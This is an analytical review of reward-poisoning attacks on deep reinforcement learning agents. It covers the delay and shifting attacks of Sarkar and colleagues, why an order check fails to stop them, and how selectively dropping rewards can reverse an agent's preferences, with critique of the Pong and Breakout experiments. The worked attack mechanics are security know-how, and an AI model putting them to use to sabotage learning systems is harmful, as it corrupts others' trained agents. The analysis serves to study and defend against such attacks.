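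In the system Ramstedt and colleagues studied, the agent reuses its last observation whenever no new one has arrived, so the delay can grow by one at each step. The order check stops the attacker from publishing the same reward twice, so the lag can grow only on steps when the attacker publishes nothing.

In the Pong example, the attacker was already holding back the zeros from steps 58 and 59 when the +1 arrived at step 60. With the order check in place and no further pauses, it could publish the +1 at step 60, 61 or 62, or drop it. To delay the +1 until step 63, it would have to pause once more.

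### What one pause buys without the check

An attacker who doesn't have to preserve the order of rewards can keep rearranging them indefinitely after a single pause. The table compares one way to do this with what an attacker could do under the order check after the same pause.

| Step | Published without the check | Lag | Published with the check | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | – | nothing | – |
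| 1 | reward from step 1 | 0 | reward from step 0 | 1 |
| 2 | reward from step 0 | 2 | reward from step 1 | 1 |
| 3 | reward from step 3 | 0 | reward from step 2 | 1 |
| 4 | reward from step 2 | 2 | reward from step 4 | 0 |
| 5 | reward from step 5 | 0 | reward from step 5 | 0 |
| 6 | reward from step 4 | 2 | reward from step 6 | 0 |

Without the check, the attacker always holds one old reward and can keep swapping it for a new one, unless it lets a reward expire. With the check, it drops the reward from step 3 to publish the one from step 4. The lag then falls to zero, and the attacker can do nothing more until it pauses again.

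The unconstrained attacker can also delay a single reward. It can publish an old reward in place of a +1, then credit the +1 to any of the next eight actions. The +1 replaces that action's own reward, but the rewards in between arrive on time. Under the order check, an attacker that delays a +1 by eight steps must hold back eight rewards at once. It must then also deliver the rewards that follow the +1 late, or drop some of them.

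A lag in the rewards matters less in a game like Pong, where nearly all the rewards are zeros and shifting them changes nothing. An attacker could build up a lag during a rally, which would then delay the reward when someone wins the point. For a car that receives a different reward at every step, the same lag would affect every reward.

### The shifting algorithm

Sarkar and colleagues built a second attack that obeys the order check. It works in rounds, using a buffer that holds eight rewards:

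1. The learner takes an action, and the attacker puts the resulting reward into the buffer.
2. If the buffer isn't full, the attacker publishes nothing.
3. Once the buffer is full, the attacker's Q-network chooses a "drop-index" $i$ from 1 to 4, using the same information as in the unconstrained attack.
4. The attacker drops the oldest $i$ rewards and publishes the rest in order.
5. The learner pairs the published rewards with its transitions and trains on them as usual.
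6. The attacker calculates its own reward from the same stand-in formulas as before and updates its Q-network.

It is unclear how many rewards step 4 drops. The paper's listing drops those stored "from index 0 to i", which is $i+1$ rewards if the numbering starts at zero. The most it can drop is therefore either four or five rewards out of eight.

The paper compares this attack with a random version, which picks its drop-index $i$ at random from 0 to 4 instead of using a Q-network. If $i$ is the number of rewards dropped, the random attacker sometimes publishes all eight rewards, while the learned one must drop at least one.

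The shifting attacker has far fewer choices than the unconstrained one. It chooses once each time its buffer fills up, from four options in the learned version and five in the random one. The unconstrained attacker can pick any of up to eight stored rewards at each step, which gives up to $8^8$, or 16,777,216, sequences over eight steps. Many of these sequences would have the same effect in Pong, and some are impossible because rewards expire.

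The order check alone would leave the attacker more options than this. With eight rewards in the buffer, the attacker could keep or drop each one and still publish the rest in order, which would give it $2^8$, or 256, options. Sarkar and colleagues' attacker can drop only the oldest rewards, so it can't, for example, publish the first three, drop the fourth and shift only those that follow. A more flexible attacker that also obeyed the check should do at least as well as theirs.

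### Eight actions and six rewards

A small example shows how much harm an attacker can do by dropping rewards just once. Suppose an agent takes eight actions, earning 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one. The attacker waits until its buffer is full, drops the first two rewards and publishes the other six. The learner still has all eight transitions and pairs the rewards with them in order, starting from the first transition.

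| Transition | Action | Reward earned | Reward received | Step that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | bad | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | bad | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | good | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | good | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | bad | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | bad | 0 | none | – |
| 8 | good | 1 | none | – |

The numbers in the last column increase all the way down, so all six rewards pass the order check. Yet every good action that receives a reward gets 0, and every bad one gets 1. Checking the average reward would not reveal the attack either, because it is 0.5 both before and after.

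The effect depends on how many rewards the attacker drops:

| Rewards dropped | Average reward for good actions | Average reward for bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Dropping four rewards does no harm beyond the loss of data, because the pattern of actions repeats every four steps and the remaining rewards are still paired with actions of the right kind. Real play is much less regular, so a complete reversal like this one would be rare. But the attacker sees all eight actions and rewards before it chooses, so it can work out which of its options does the most damage.

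### Lag or lead

In this example, the learner credits each reward to a transition two steps earlier than its own, which is a lead of two, the opposite of a lag. This can't happen if the learner pairs rewards on arrival, because no reward arrives before the agent has earned it. For a lead to occur, the learner has to store its transitions and assign the first reward it accepts to the first transition, the second to the second, and so on.

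If the learner pairs rewards in sequence like this, pauses do no harm, because the transitions simply wait longer. But every drop moves all the later rewards one place earlier, and the attacker can't undo the shift by pausing. The two ways of pairing therefore respond to the attacker's moves quite differently:

| Attacker's move | Learner pairs on arrival | Learner pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|
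| Pause for one step | Lag grows by one | No effect on the pairing |
| Drop one reward | Lag shrinks by one | Lead grows by one |

It isn't clear which kind of learner Sarkar and colleagues used. In their introduction, they describe an attacker who shifts rewards "into the future", which sounds like a lag. In their definition of the attack, rewards are "shifted forward (effectively, dropping some of these)", which fits a lead better, since dropping the rewards at the front of a queue moves the others up. They add in the definition that the published rewards are "aligned in the corresponding temporal sequence with states and actions", but don't explain where the alignment starts.

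The algorithm listing numbers the published rewards in order and pairs the $t$-th reward with the $t$-th transition. Taken literally, this means the rewards run further ahead of their transitions as the game goes on. If the attacker dropped two rewards out of every eight, the 750th transition would get the true reward for step 1,000, a lead of 250 steps. This seems to conflict with the paper's description of a shift by a bounded number of steps.

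A more natural reading is that the learner starts afresh each time the buffer fills, as in the eight-action example, so the lead is never more than four or five steps. The listing would then need a rule for the transitions left over at the end of each round, but it doesn't include one. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the shifted rewards only as "temporally consistent", which would fit a shift in either direction.

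The attack is harder when rewards lag behind their actions than when they lead. Suppose the attacker published the same six rewards one at a time from step 9 onwards, to a learner that pairs rewards with actions on arrival. The rewards would land on actions 9 to 14, each six steps late. If the agent happened to repeat its pattern of actions, this would again reverse every reward. But the attacker would have to choose at step 8 how many rewards to drop, before the agent had taken any of those actions, so it would have to predict them. With a lead, the agent has already taken the actions when the attacker makes this choice.

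### What the learner does while it waits

The paper also leaves open what happens on the steps when the attacker publishes nothing. The agent must keep acting for the attack to work. If it waited for each reward before acting again, the environment would produce no further rewards and the buffer would never fill. The attacker could then halt the agent's training but could not mix up the pairing.

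If the agent keeps acting, the learner can set the transitions aside until their rewards arrive, as in the eight-action example. It can also discard any transition that has no reward, which wastes experience but puts nothing false into its memory.

It can also fill the gap with a number. The delayed agents of Ramstedt and colleagues record a reward of 0 when no new observation has arrived, and the next observation brings the sum of all the rewards the agent has missed. This requires the robot to keep a running total of its rewards and send it with each observation, so that the agent can subtract the last total it received.

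If a learner recorded zeros without such a total, pausing alone would be an attack. In Pong a false zero usually makes no difference, because the true reward is nearly always zero. But if a car's reward is minus its distance from the centre of the lane, zero is the highest possible reward, and the car would receive it at every pause, whatever it was doing.

In earlier versions of their work, Ramstedt and colleagues had the agent repeat its last reward instead, and they still suggest this where a running total isn't possible. They warn that this makes the rewards noisier, but an attacker could do more damage with it. If the attacker paused for eight steps just after publishing a +1, the learner would record nine points instead of one. The order check would not prevent this, because the attacker would have published nothing out of order.

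## What the experiments found

Sarkar and colleagues tested their attacks on agents learning to play Pong and Breakout, with and without the order check. Without the check, every attack prevented the agent from learning to play. In Pong, an attacker who carefully chose how many rewards to drop did almost as much damage even with the check. The results for Breakout, and for an attacker who drops rewards at random, are harder to interpret.

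### How they tested the attacks

The learner and the attacker both used Double DQN, which replaces the usual DQN target with

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q\Big(s_{t+1},\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a';\theta);\ \theta^{-}\Big)$$

Here the current parameters $\theta$ choose the next action and the older copy $\theta^{-}$ estimates its value. Ordinary DQN uses the older copy for both, so it tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates.

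Both networks also had a duelling architecture, which estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, separately from the advantage of each action, $A(s,a)$. The network then combines the two:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} A(s,b)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced the design, gives an example of why it helps. After Double DQN training on the Atari game Seaquest, the best action in a state was worth on average only about 0.04 more than the second best, while the state itself was worth about 15. Small errors in the updates can therefore change which action the agent prefers. A duelling network copes better with such errors, so the learner in these experiments was probably not an unusually fragile kind of DQN.

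The maximum delay was usually eight steps, and the shifting attacks used a buffer of eight rewards and a maximum drop-index of 4. The experiments used versions of the games from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments, that advance by one frame per step. Most developers add code that repeats each action for four frames, but Sarkar and colleagues don't mention whether they did. Since Atari games run at 60 frames a second, a delay of eight steps could be 0.13 or 0.53 seconds of play. The longer delay would be much more disruptive, because the ball moves a long way in half a second.

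The researchers compared their learned attack with the random and fixed-delay attacks when there was no order check, and only with random shifting when there was one. After every training episode, they had the learner play test episodes and recorded its total reward.

For targeted attacks, they measured the success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{visits to target states in which the agent takes a target action}}{\text{all visits to target states}}$$

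If the poisoned agent reaches 200 positions in the test games where a well-trained agent would have moved, and it stays still in 120 of them, the success rate is 60 per cent. The measure covers only the positions that the poisoned agent reaches, which may be quite different from those a good player would reach.

### Results without the check

All the untargeted attacks left the agent with a score of nearly −21 in Pong and nearly zero in Breakout. The learned attack, the random attack and the fixed delay performed about equally well. Sarkar and colleagues plot their results as curves and discuss only a few of them as numbers, so they describe normal training simply as highly effective. *Dueling Network Architectures* provides a useful comparison, because it reports scores for the same combination of Double DQN and a duelling network:

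| | Pong | Breakout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 1.7 | *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Human player | 14.6 | 30.5 | same |
| Normal training | 21.0 | 345.3 | same |
| Any untargeted attack, no order check | nearly −21 | nearly 0 | Sarkar and colleagues |
| Learned shifting attack, with order check | near −20 | "far below" normal | same |

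A player that presses buttons at random wins about one point every three games of Pong. The poisoned agents did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. An agent can easily do worse than random play without having learned anything subtle. One that always pressed "up", for example, would keep its paddle at the top of the screen and miss nearly every ball.

The attacks clearly worked, but the results don't establish which is strongest, because every attack brought scores close to the lowest possible, which is −21 in Pong and zero in Breakout. In a harder test, a cleverly chosen sequence of rewards might do far more harm than a random one.

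The test of longer delays has the same problem. Raising the maximum delay from 8 to 16 steps made the attack only very slightly more effective. Sarkar and colleagues found this surprising, but the scores had almost no room to fall further. Delays of one, two or four steps would have been more informative, because they might have shown how late rewards can be before the agent stops learning.

The researchers conclude that "essentially any reshuffling of rewards entirely prevents effective learning". This goes further than their evidence, because they attacked the agent throughout training and did not report what happens if only some of the rewards arrive late. In earlier work on changing reward values, Xu, Zeng and Singh found that corrupting a small fraction of training steps was enough, but their attacker could choose much more damaging rewards.

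Of these results, the one for the fixed delay matters most for the order check. Sarkar and colleagues list the delay among the attacks on an unprotected learner, but it keeps the rewards in order, so the check would not have stopped it. The delay left the agent with a score of nearly −21 in Pong, at least as bad as anything their purpose-built shifting attack achieved.

### Results with the check

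In Pong, the learned shifting attack left the agent with a score of around −20. If the score was exactly −20, the agent won one point per game and was less than 2 per cent of the way from random play to normal training. The order check therefore made almost no practical difference to the learned attack in this game.

The check may have made more difference in Breakout. Sarkar and colleagues report that the score was nearly zero without the check, but with it they say only that the score was still far below what the agent could achieve without an attack. A score of 100 would fit that description, since normal training can reach about 345. But an agent that scored 100 would clearly have learned to play, because that is nearly 60 times the score of a random player and more than three times that of the human player in the table.

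Elsewhere in the same discussion, they write that learned and random shifting both did as much harm as the attacks on a learner with no order check. In the introduction, they claim only that the attacks remain nearly as effective. In the abstract, they make the still weaker claim that the check is not enough to make the learner robust. The results for Pong and the fixed-delay attack are enough to support the claim in the abstract.

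The strongest version of the claim is hard to reconcile with another finding. Under the order check, the learned attack did noticeably more damage than random shifting, and the gap between them grew as training went on. In Pong, an untrained agent starts close to the lowest possible score, and the learned attack kept it there. Since the score had little room to fall, the gap must have grown mainly because the agent facing random shifts was getting better at the game.

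This suggests that the order check gives some protection against an attacker who doesn't know which rewards to drop. Without the check, publishing rewards at random prevented almost all learning. With it, random shifting still did harm, but the agent seems to have made some progress. The discussion of the results gives no scores for random shifting in either game, so the amount of progress is unclear.

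The comparison between the random and learned attackers also has a problem. If the drop-index is the number of rewards dropped, the random attacker, whose index can be 0, drops nothing in about one round out of five. If the learner also starts pairing afresh in each round, all eight rewards in those rounds go to the right actions. The learned attacker never allows such a round, whatever its Q-network has learned.

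Some of the learned attack's advantage could therefore come from always dropping at least one reward, rather than from choosing well. The simplest test would be to compare it with an attacker that picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, or one that always drops two, but Sarkar and colleagues don't report either comparison. If their algorithm is instead read so that an index of 0 already drops one reward, the random attacker also shifts the rewards in every round, and this objection doesn't apply.

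### Attacks on an agent that can already play

In the experiments described so far, the agent began untrained, so the attacks might have worked only by preventing it from learning the basics. A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, and if its few +1s go to the wrong actions, it may never learn to return the ball. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also attacked Q-networks they had already trained to play well. A good player wins most points, so it still receives many positive rewards at the start of the attack.

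These agents also lost their skill. Without the order check, their scores fell exponentially during training, and the random and fixed-delay attacks were as harmful as the learned one. With the check, the learned shifting attack still caused an exponential fall, and random shifting greatly reduced the scores. The researchers describe the decline as exponential but don't give a rate, so we can't tell from their account how many games an attacker would need.

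This matters for any system that keeps learning after deployment. An attacker who gains control of the scheduler late could still undo earlier training, so a developer cannot protect an agent just by training it somewhere safe first, unless the agent then stops learning.

The description does not include a control run in which the same trained networks continue to learn from correctly timed rewards. Restarting DQN training can temporarily harm performance by itself, for example if the replay memory is empty or the agent goes back to taking many random actions. This seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but a control would show how much of it the attack caused.

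### Making the agent stay still

Lowering the agent's score was much easier than controlling what it does. In the targeted experiments, the attacker wanted the agent to stay still whenever a good player would have moved. With random and fixed delays, the success rate stayed near chance in Breakout and fell slightly in Pong. The learned attack did considerably better in both games and improved during training. The simple rule that rewards staying still and punishes movement was also highly effective.

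Sarkar and colleagues discuss these results without giving percentages. *Dueling Network Architectures* lists three actions in Pong and four in Breakout. If the learners had the same actions and only one counted as staying still, a random agent would have a success rate of about 33 per cent in Pong and 25 per cent in Breakout.

The targeted attacks seem to have influenced which mistakes the agent made. A broken agent could also produce a high success rate, since an agent that never moves would score 100 per cent. But the random and fixed-delay attacks also broke the agent, and it did not stay still more often than chance would predict.

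It remains uncertain how precise this control is, because the target was very simple. The attacker wanted the same action in every target state, so it could succeed by making that action more attractive everywhere. Making the agent move up in some positions and down in others would be harder, and the researchers did not test this. They also measured the targeted attacks only by success rate, not by game score. The success rate doesn't show whether the agent plays normally outside the target states, which an attacker would need in order to remain unnoticed.

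Raising the maximum delay from 8 to 16 steps did not change the success rate in either game, so having more old rewards to choose from apparently gave the attacker no extra control. This result is more informative than the corresponding one for untargeted attacks, because the success rate could have risen unless it was already close to 100 per cent.

With the order check in place, the targeted shifting attack still had a higher success rate than random shifting in both games, and its lead grew during training. It did so even though the attacker could only choose one of four drop-indices each time its buffer filled. Sarkar and colleagues don't compare this success rate with the one they obtained without the check, so we can't tell how much of the attacker's control the check took away. They also don't report results for a version of the simple rule that obeys the check, so it is unclear whether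 an attacker would still need a Q-network.

### What could change the picture

The paper has no table of results, and its description of the experiments doesn't give the number of training runs behind each curve or the variation between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found a similar weakness in most published comparisons on standard benchmarks, which report only single average figures and ignore the uncertainty that comes from a small number of runs. In its case study on Atari games, a more careful statistical analysis led to substantially different conclusions.

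Error bars don't necessarily solve the problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, examined how often 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from a few runs contain the true value. The standard method, which repeatedly resamples the available results, often failed. The paper recommends at least 100 runs for each combination of algorithm and environment, which would require 20 to 50 times as much computing as researchers normally use.

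Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain Sarkar and colleagues' main result. Normal training can take a Pong agent's score from about −21 to about 21, and several different attacks in two games all left the agent at the bottom of the scoring range. Random variation could, however, account for the small effect of doubling the delay, or for the one-point difference in Pong between attacks with and without the order check. The learned shifting attack probably does outperform random shifting, because its lead appeared in both games and grew over time, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

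Extra test games may add little information, because the researchers chose a version of the games in which the random seed determines everything except the agent's choices. If they used the same seed each time and the agent always took its highest-rated action, every test game at a given point in training would be identical. They don't mention whether they varied the seed. To measure how reliable the attacks are, they would need to repeat the training as well as the test games.

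Another researcher would also have to guess the learning rate, the size of the replay memory and the discount factor to repeat the work, because the paper doesn't give them. The algorithm listings leave the discount factor out of the learner's target, although the main text includes it, which is probably a slip. The discount factor controls how much a misplaced reward affects earlier actions, so its value could change how well the attack works.

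Most rewards in Pong and Breakout are zero, so a delay changes few of them. In the researchers' own example, a car's reward depends on its distance from the centre of the lane, so a delay would affect every reward. But that distance changes gradually, so a reward that is a few steps late might be nearly correct. The Atari results don't show which of these two effects would matter more for the car.

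Sarkar and colleagues plausibly say that their attacks would work unchanged on other learners in the DQN family. But they tested no learner that uses the return of a whole episode, as REINFORCE does, and none that adds up several rewards before relying on its own estimates. Their conclusion that current deep reinforcement learning falls far short of adequate robustness is therefore broader than the experiments behind it.

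### Later reception and an earlier test

Sarkar and colleagues presented their work in October 2022 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. No one appears to have published a replication since. Repeating the experiments would not be expensive, because the originals ran on a single server with three ordinary graphics cards of a model first sold in 2017.

The fullest later discussion is in the 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues, who credit the paper with first identifying this weakness. They summarise the experiments but did not repeat them, and some of their details differ from the original. They call the method "Asynchronous Reward Injection", a name that Sarkar and colleagues don't use, and report that the targeted attack produced the chosen action in 75 per cent of target states. This figure isn't in the original text and may be an estimate from one of the plots.

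Wu and colleagues also classify the attack as black-box, meaning that the attacker can't see inside the learner's model. That is correct for the random and fixed-delay attacks, but in the learned attacks the attacker reads the learner's Q-network at every step. Readers of the survey might therefore think that an attacker could steer the agent without this access. Wu and colleagues are more careful about the order check than parts of the original paper are. They conclude that shifted rewards can still substantially reduce learning, but don't claim that shifting rewards does as much harm as delivering them in any order.

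The closest independent evidence predates the attack paper, and its result is very different. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, studied ordinary delays with no attacker. They placed a buffer between the environment and the agent that held back every reward for a fixed number of steps, as the fixed-delay attack does.

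The agents controlled four simulated bodies: a cart that swings up a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a humanoid. The experiments trained two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each task, and every experiment was repeated with five random seeds. Both algorithms coped much better with late rewards than with late observations or actions. Performance generally didn't fall significantly until the reward delay reached about 100 steps, but the humanoid, the most complicated body, got worse quickly as the delay increased.

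Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the agent can still learn from a late reward because it can eventually credit that reward to an action that helped earn it. They add that this is harder in complicated tasks, where it is less obvious which actions helped.

A fixed delay of eight steps ruined training in Pong and Breakout, while much longer delays did little harm to most of the simulated bodies. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks and different learners. D4PG, for instance, adds up the rewards from several steps before using its own estimates, while the learner in the Atari experiments uses only one reward at a time. An engineer could not predict from the Atari results alone how badly late rewards would affect a robot.

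## Why correctly ordered rewards can still teach the wrong behaviour

The order check protects the sequence of rewards, but a learner also needs each reward to depend on the action it is paired with. Matching outcomes to the actions that led to them is called credit assignment. Liotet notes that late rewards barely affect the final policy if the learner can tell which transition each one came from, because it eventually credits them correctly. A learner that pairs each reward with an action as the reward arrives can't do this. How much this harms learning depends on whether later states show what happened earlier and on how many rewards the learner adds up.

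### What a constant lag does to the averages

Suppose that every reward arrives $k$ steps late, so at step $t$ the learner saves $(s_t, a_t, r_{t-k}, s_{t+1})$. Over many games, the reward it credits to action $a$ in state $s$ averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t-k} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The agent earned $r_{t-k}$ before it chose $a_t$, and it chose $a_t$ by looking only at $s_t$. Once we know the state, the action therefore tells us nothing more about the past. If $h$ is any history that leads up to step $t$, Bayes' rule gives

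$$P(h \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(h \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = P(h \mid s_t)$$

The average credited reward is then the same for every action in a given state. If we call it $\bar r_k(s)$, the one-step learner is solving

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The learner now faces a different problem from the one its designers set. Its action no longer affects the first term, so it can prefer one action to another only because that action leads to a better next state, meaning one that tends to come after high rewards.

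*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) analyses a related problem, in which the agent's state leaves out part of the relevant past. The Q-learning update then consists of its usual term and an offset caused by the missing information.

### Two states and two actions

In one simple example, an environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does. In each state, a good action earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. A website that recommends one article to each visitor is similar, because the next visitor arrives whether or not the last one clicked.

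With correct pairing and $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning values the good action at 10 and the bad one at 9. The gap of 1 equals the difference in their immediate rewards.

If every reward arrives one step late, the learner credits each action with the reward for the previous action, which the agent took in the other state. If the agent has been choosing at random, this reward averages 0.5 after either action, and both values settle at 5. The gap between them is 0, so the learned values don't favour the good action, and an agent that chooses at random earns 0.5 per step instead of 1.

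A lag can also undo what an agent already knows. Suppose the agent plays perfectly, valuing the good action at 10 and the bad one at 9, when the lag begins. Nearly every reward is now 1. When the agent does, rarely, try the bad action, the learner credits it with the 1 from the step before, so its target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each of these updates removes a tenth of the gap between the two values, which shrinks from 1 to about 0.35 after ten updates. Sarkar and colleagues also reported an exponential decline, in the scores of their pre-trained networks, but their networks and games are far more complicated, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

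*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure when the agent receives one combined reward at the end of each interval of several steps. In one example, the usual one-step update misleads the agent even if its policy is already optimal.

These calculations assume that all the data come from a single policy. A DQN learner's memory mixes data from many stages of training, which can create a spurious gap between the estimated values of actions. Suppose that in half of the saved transitions the agent earned an average of 0.2 in the first state and then chose action $x$ in the second, while in the other half it earned 0.8 and then chose $y$. With a one-step lag, $y$ appears to be worth 0.6 more than $x$, although neither action affected those rewards. This kind of bias could push the agent towards either action, and Han and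 colleagues identify one in their own setting.

### When a lag is harmless

A small change to the two-state example makes the lag almost harmless. Suppose the agent can see a lamp that lights up for one step after each reward of 1. The learner still credits the 1 to the following step, but the lamp is always lit on that step, so it learns that states with a lit lamp are worth 1 more than the others. Since only the good action leads to a lit lamp, the gap between the actions is $\gamma \times 1 = 0.9$.

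In general, if $s_t$ always reveals $r_{t-k}$, then $\bar r_k(s_t)$ equals $r_{t-k}$ exactly. If the game goes on indefinitely, the discounted sum of the credited rewards is

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^t r_{t-k} = \gamma^k \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

The lag multiplies every policy's return by the same number, so the best policy doesn't change. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a lag of eight steps, that number is about 0.92. In a game that ends, the learner also loses the last eight rewards.

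Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally in *RUDDER* that, for undiscounted returns, moving rewards around within an episode doesn't change which policies are best, provided that every episode keeps its total. But a one-step learner may be unable to find those policies. In the two-state example without the lamp, the best policy under a lag is still to choose the good action every time, yet the learner can't distinguish the two actions.

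### The Pong puzzle

Pong seems to give the learner a visible sign that a point has just been scored, because the ball is out of play for a moment and the score at the top of the screen has changed. If the learner receives the +1 for winning a point eight steps late, it should still learn that the situation just after a won point is valuable. The one-step updates could then carry that value back to the stroke that won the point. Since that stroke already comes well before the reward, another eight steps should make little difference.

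In the experiments, however, a fixed delay of eight steps left the agent with nearly the lowest possible score. There are several possible explanations.

**The agent may not see who won the point.** Sarkar and colleagues describe the game's states as full colour screens, but don't say whether the network received them uncropped. Mnih and colleagues cropped their images roughly to the playing area, which could remove the score. A DQN agent also usually sees only its last four images. Eight steps after a point, these no longer show which side the ball left from. If the screen looks the same after a win as after a loss, even for a few steps, the learner gives both situations the same value, and credit for the point can't reach earlier steps. The one-step learner would then have the same problem as the two-state agent without a lamp.

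**The lag may only have slowed learning.** An untrained agent gets very few +1s, so it might have recovered with longer training. Slower learning wouldn't explain why agents that could already play got worse, unless restarting their training caused some of the decline.

**The neural network may have been unstable.** The derivation describes long-run averages, which a network trained on small random batches may never reach. Han and colleagues point out that rewards that arrive late and combined also make the updates noisier.

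**A coding error may explain the result.** The fixed delay is exactly δ steps, the longest the attacker can hold a reward before dropping it, so an off-by-one error could have discarded every reward. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but it would produce the same result in both games.

### Independent tests of a fixed delay

Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) provide the most relevant independent evidence in *MDP Playground*, a set of tools for testing how learning algorithms cope with particular difficulties. They delayed rewards by 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps in four Atari games and tested DQN, Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) and A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds per setting.

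Performance generally fell as the delay grew, but by very different amounts in different games. The drops were largest in Q\*bert, smaller in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and smallest in Breakout, where many tests showed no drop. For DQN, a delay's effect on Breakout did not correlate with its effect on a simple artificial task.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero score Sarkar and colleagues report for Breakout. A longer delay in playing time can't explain it. Rajan and colleagues used four frames per step, so their eight steps lasted about half a second, at least as long as the delay in the attack experiments. The choice of network doesn't seem to explain it either, because Rainbow includes both Double DQN and the duelling design. The tests were noisy, however, and did not include Pong.

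Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout is less sensitive because it already has long waits between a stroke and its reward. They believe Q\*bert has the shortest waits of the four games. Another possible reason, based on the derivation, is that a broken brick stays missing, so later screens still show that the agent has scored. Both may be true. A long natural wait makes a few extra steps matter less, but the value still has to travel back through the states in between.

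On the artificial tasks, which have eight states and eight actions, every algorithm did well without a delay and worse with one. Q-learning with a table gave similar results, so a delay can harm a one-step learner even without a neural network. The harm comes from the missing information, as expected from the two-state example.

A fixed delay can seriously harm a one-step learner, but doesn't always, and a delay of eight steps isn't enough to ruin DQN's performance in every Atari game. The Pong result remains unexplained. Repeating that experiment with delays of one, two, four and eight steps, with and without the score visible, would test the most interesting possible explanation.

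### A lead hides the action's own reward

A learner that pairs rewards in sequence faces a lead instead of a lag. With a lead of $k$ steps, it credits $a_t$ with $r_{t+k}$. This reward can depend on $a_t$, because an action affects later states. But the action's own reward, $r_t$, and the rewards for the next $k-1$ steps go to earlier actions.

In the two-state example, a lead of one step is as bad as a lag of one step. The learner credits each action with the next action's reward, which doesn't depend on the current action, so the gap is again 0. Adding a lamp doesn't help this time, because the learner has already used the reward by the time it reaches the action. With a lag, the reward arrives after the action, so the learner can pass its value back if the state shows what happened.

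A lead of $k$ steps matters much less when an action takes longer than $k$ steps to produce its reward. In Pong, moving the +1 four steps earlier brings it closer to the stroke that produced it, so a constant four-step lead should do little harm. A lead is more likely to do harm in tasks where an action is penalised immediately. If a robot loses 1 for every collision, for example, a lead assigns that penalty to an earlier movement, and the movement that caused the collision may appear to have no penalty.

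These conclusions about leads are all derived rather than tested. The closest experiment is the shifting attack, but any lead it had changed from round to round, so it doesn't show what a constant lead would do.

### How dropping rewards can reverse a preference

In the eight-action example, the attacker made bad actions look good by causing rewards to be paired with the wrong actions. It can also make bad actions look good when every pairing is correct. Suppose the learner pairs each reward with a transition when the reward arrives, and ignores any transition without a reward. The attacker can hold back a reward for one step, then discard it and deliver the next one instead. This doesn't delay later rewards, and it passes the order check.

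Let the good action pay 1 on 60 per cent of tries and the bad one on 40 per cent, with 0 on the rest. After 100 tries of each action, the attacker has dropped 25 rewards for each one:

| Action | 1s earned | 0s earned | Rewards dropped | Average the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 40 | 25 of the 1s | 35/75 = 0.47 |
| Bad | 40 | 60 | 25 of the 0s | 40/75 = 0.53 |

The learner comes to prefer the bad action even though every reward it accepts is genuine, in order and paired with the action that earned it. Statisticians would call the missing rewards "missing not at random". *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) defines this term for reinforcement learning to mean that the chance of a reward being missing may depend on the reward itself, even when the state and action are known.

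To do this, the attacker has to know which action the agent took. If there are only two possible rewards, dropping rewards based only on their value could raise or lower both actions' averages but could not reverse their order. A wider range of rewards makes a reversal possible. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, dropping every 10 makes the second action look worthless.

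The attacker's success also depends on whether the learner skips transitions without a reward or records zeros for them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) tests both methods on a DQN-style learner. In the two-state example, skipping these transitions would defeat the attacker, because the good action's reward is always 1 and the learner would see this from any reward that gets through. Recording zeros would let the attacker make the good action look as bad as the other one. But skipping transitions gives no such protection where some actions have random rewards.

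Dropping rewards by value doesn't explain the Pong result either. Suppose the shifting attacker always drops a +1 if it can and always keeps a −1 if it can. If it has to drop between one and four of the eight rewards in its buffer, it can remove a +1 from four of the eight positions, but has to remove a −1 only from the oldest. If the agent wins the next point with probability $p$, the average reward it receives for that point is

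$$0.5\,p - 0.875\,(1-p) = 1.375\,p - 0.875$$

Without the attack, the average would be $2p - 1$. The attack weakens the learner's reward for winning, but the average still rises with $p$, so the agent should still try to win.

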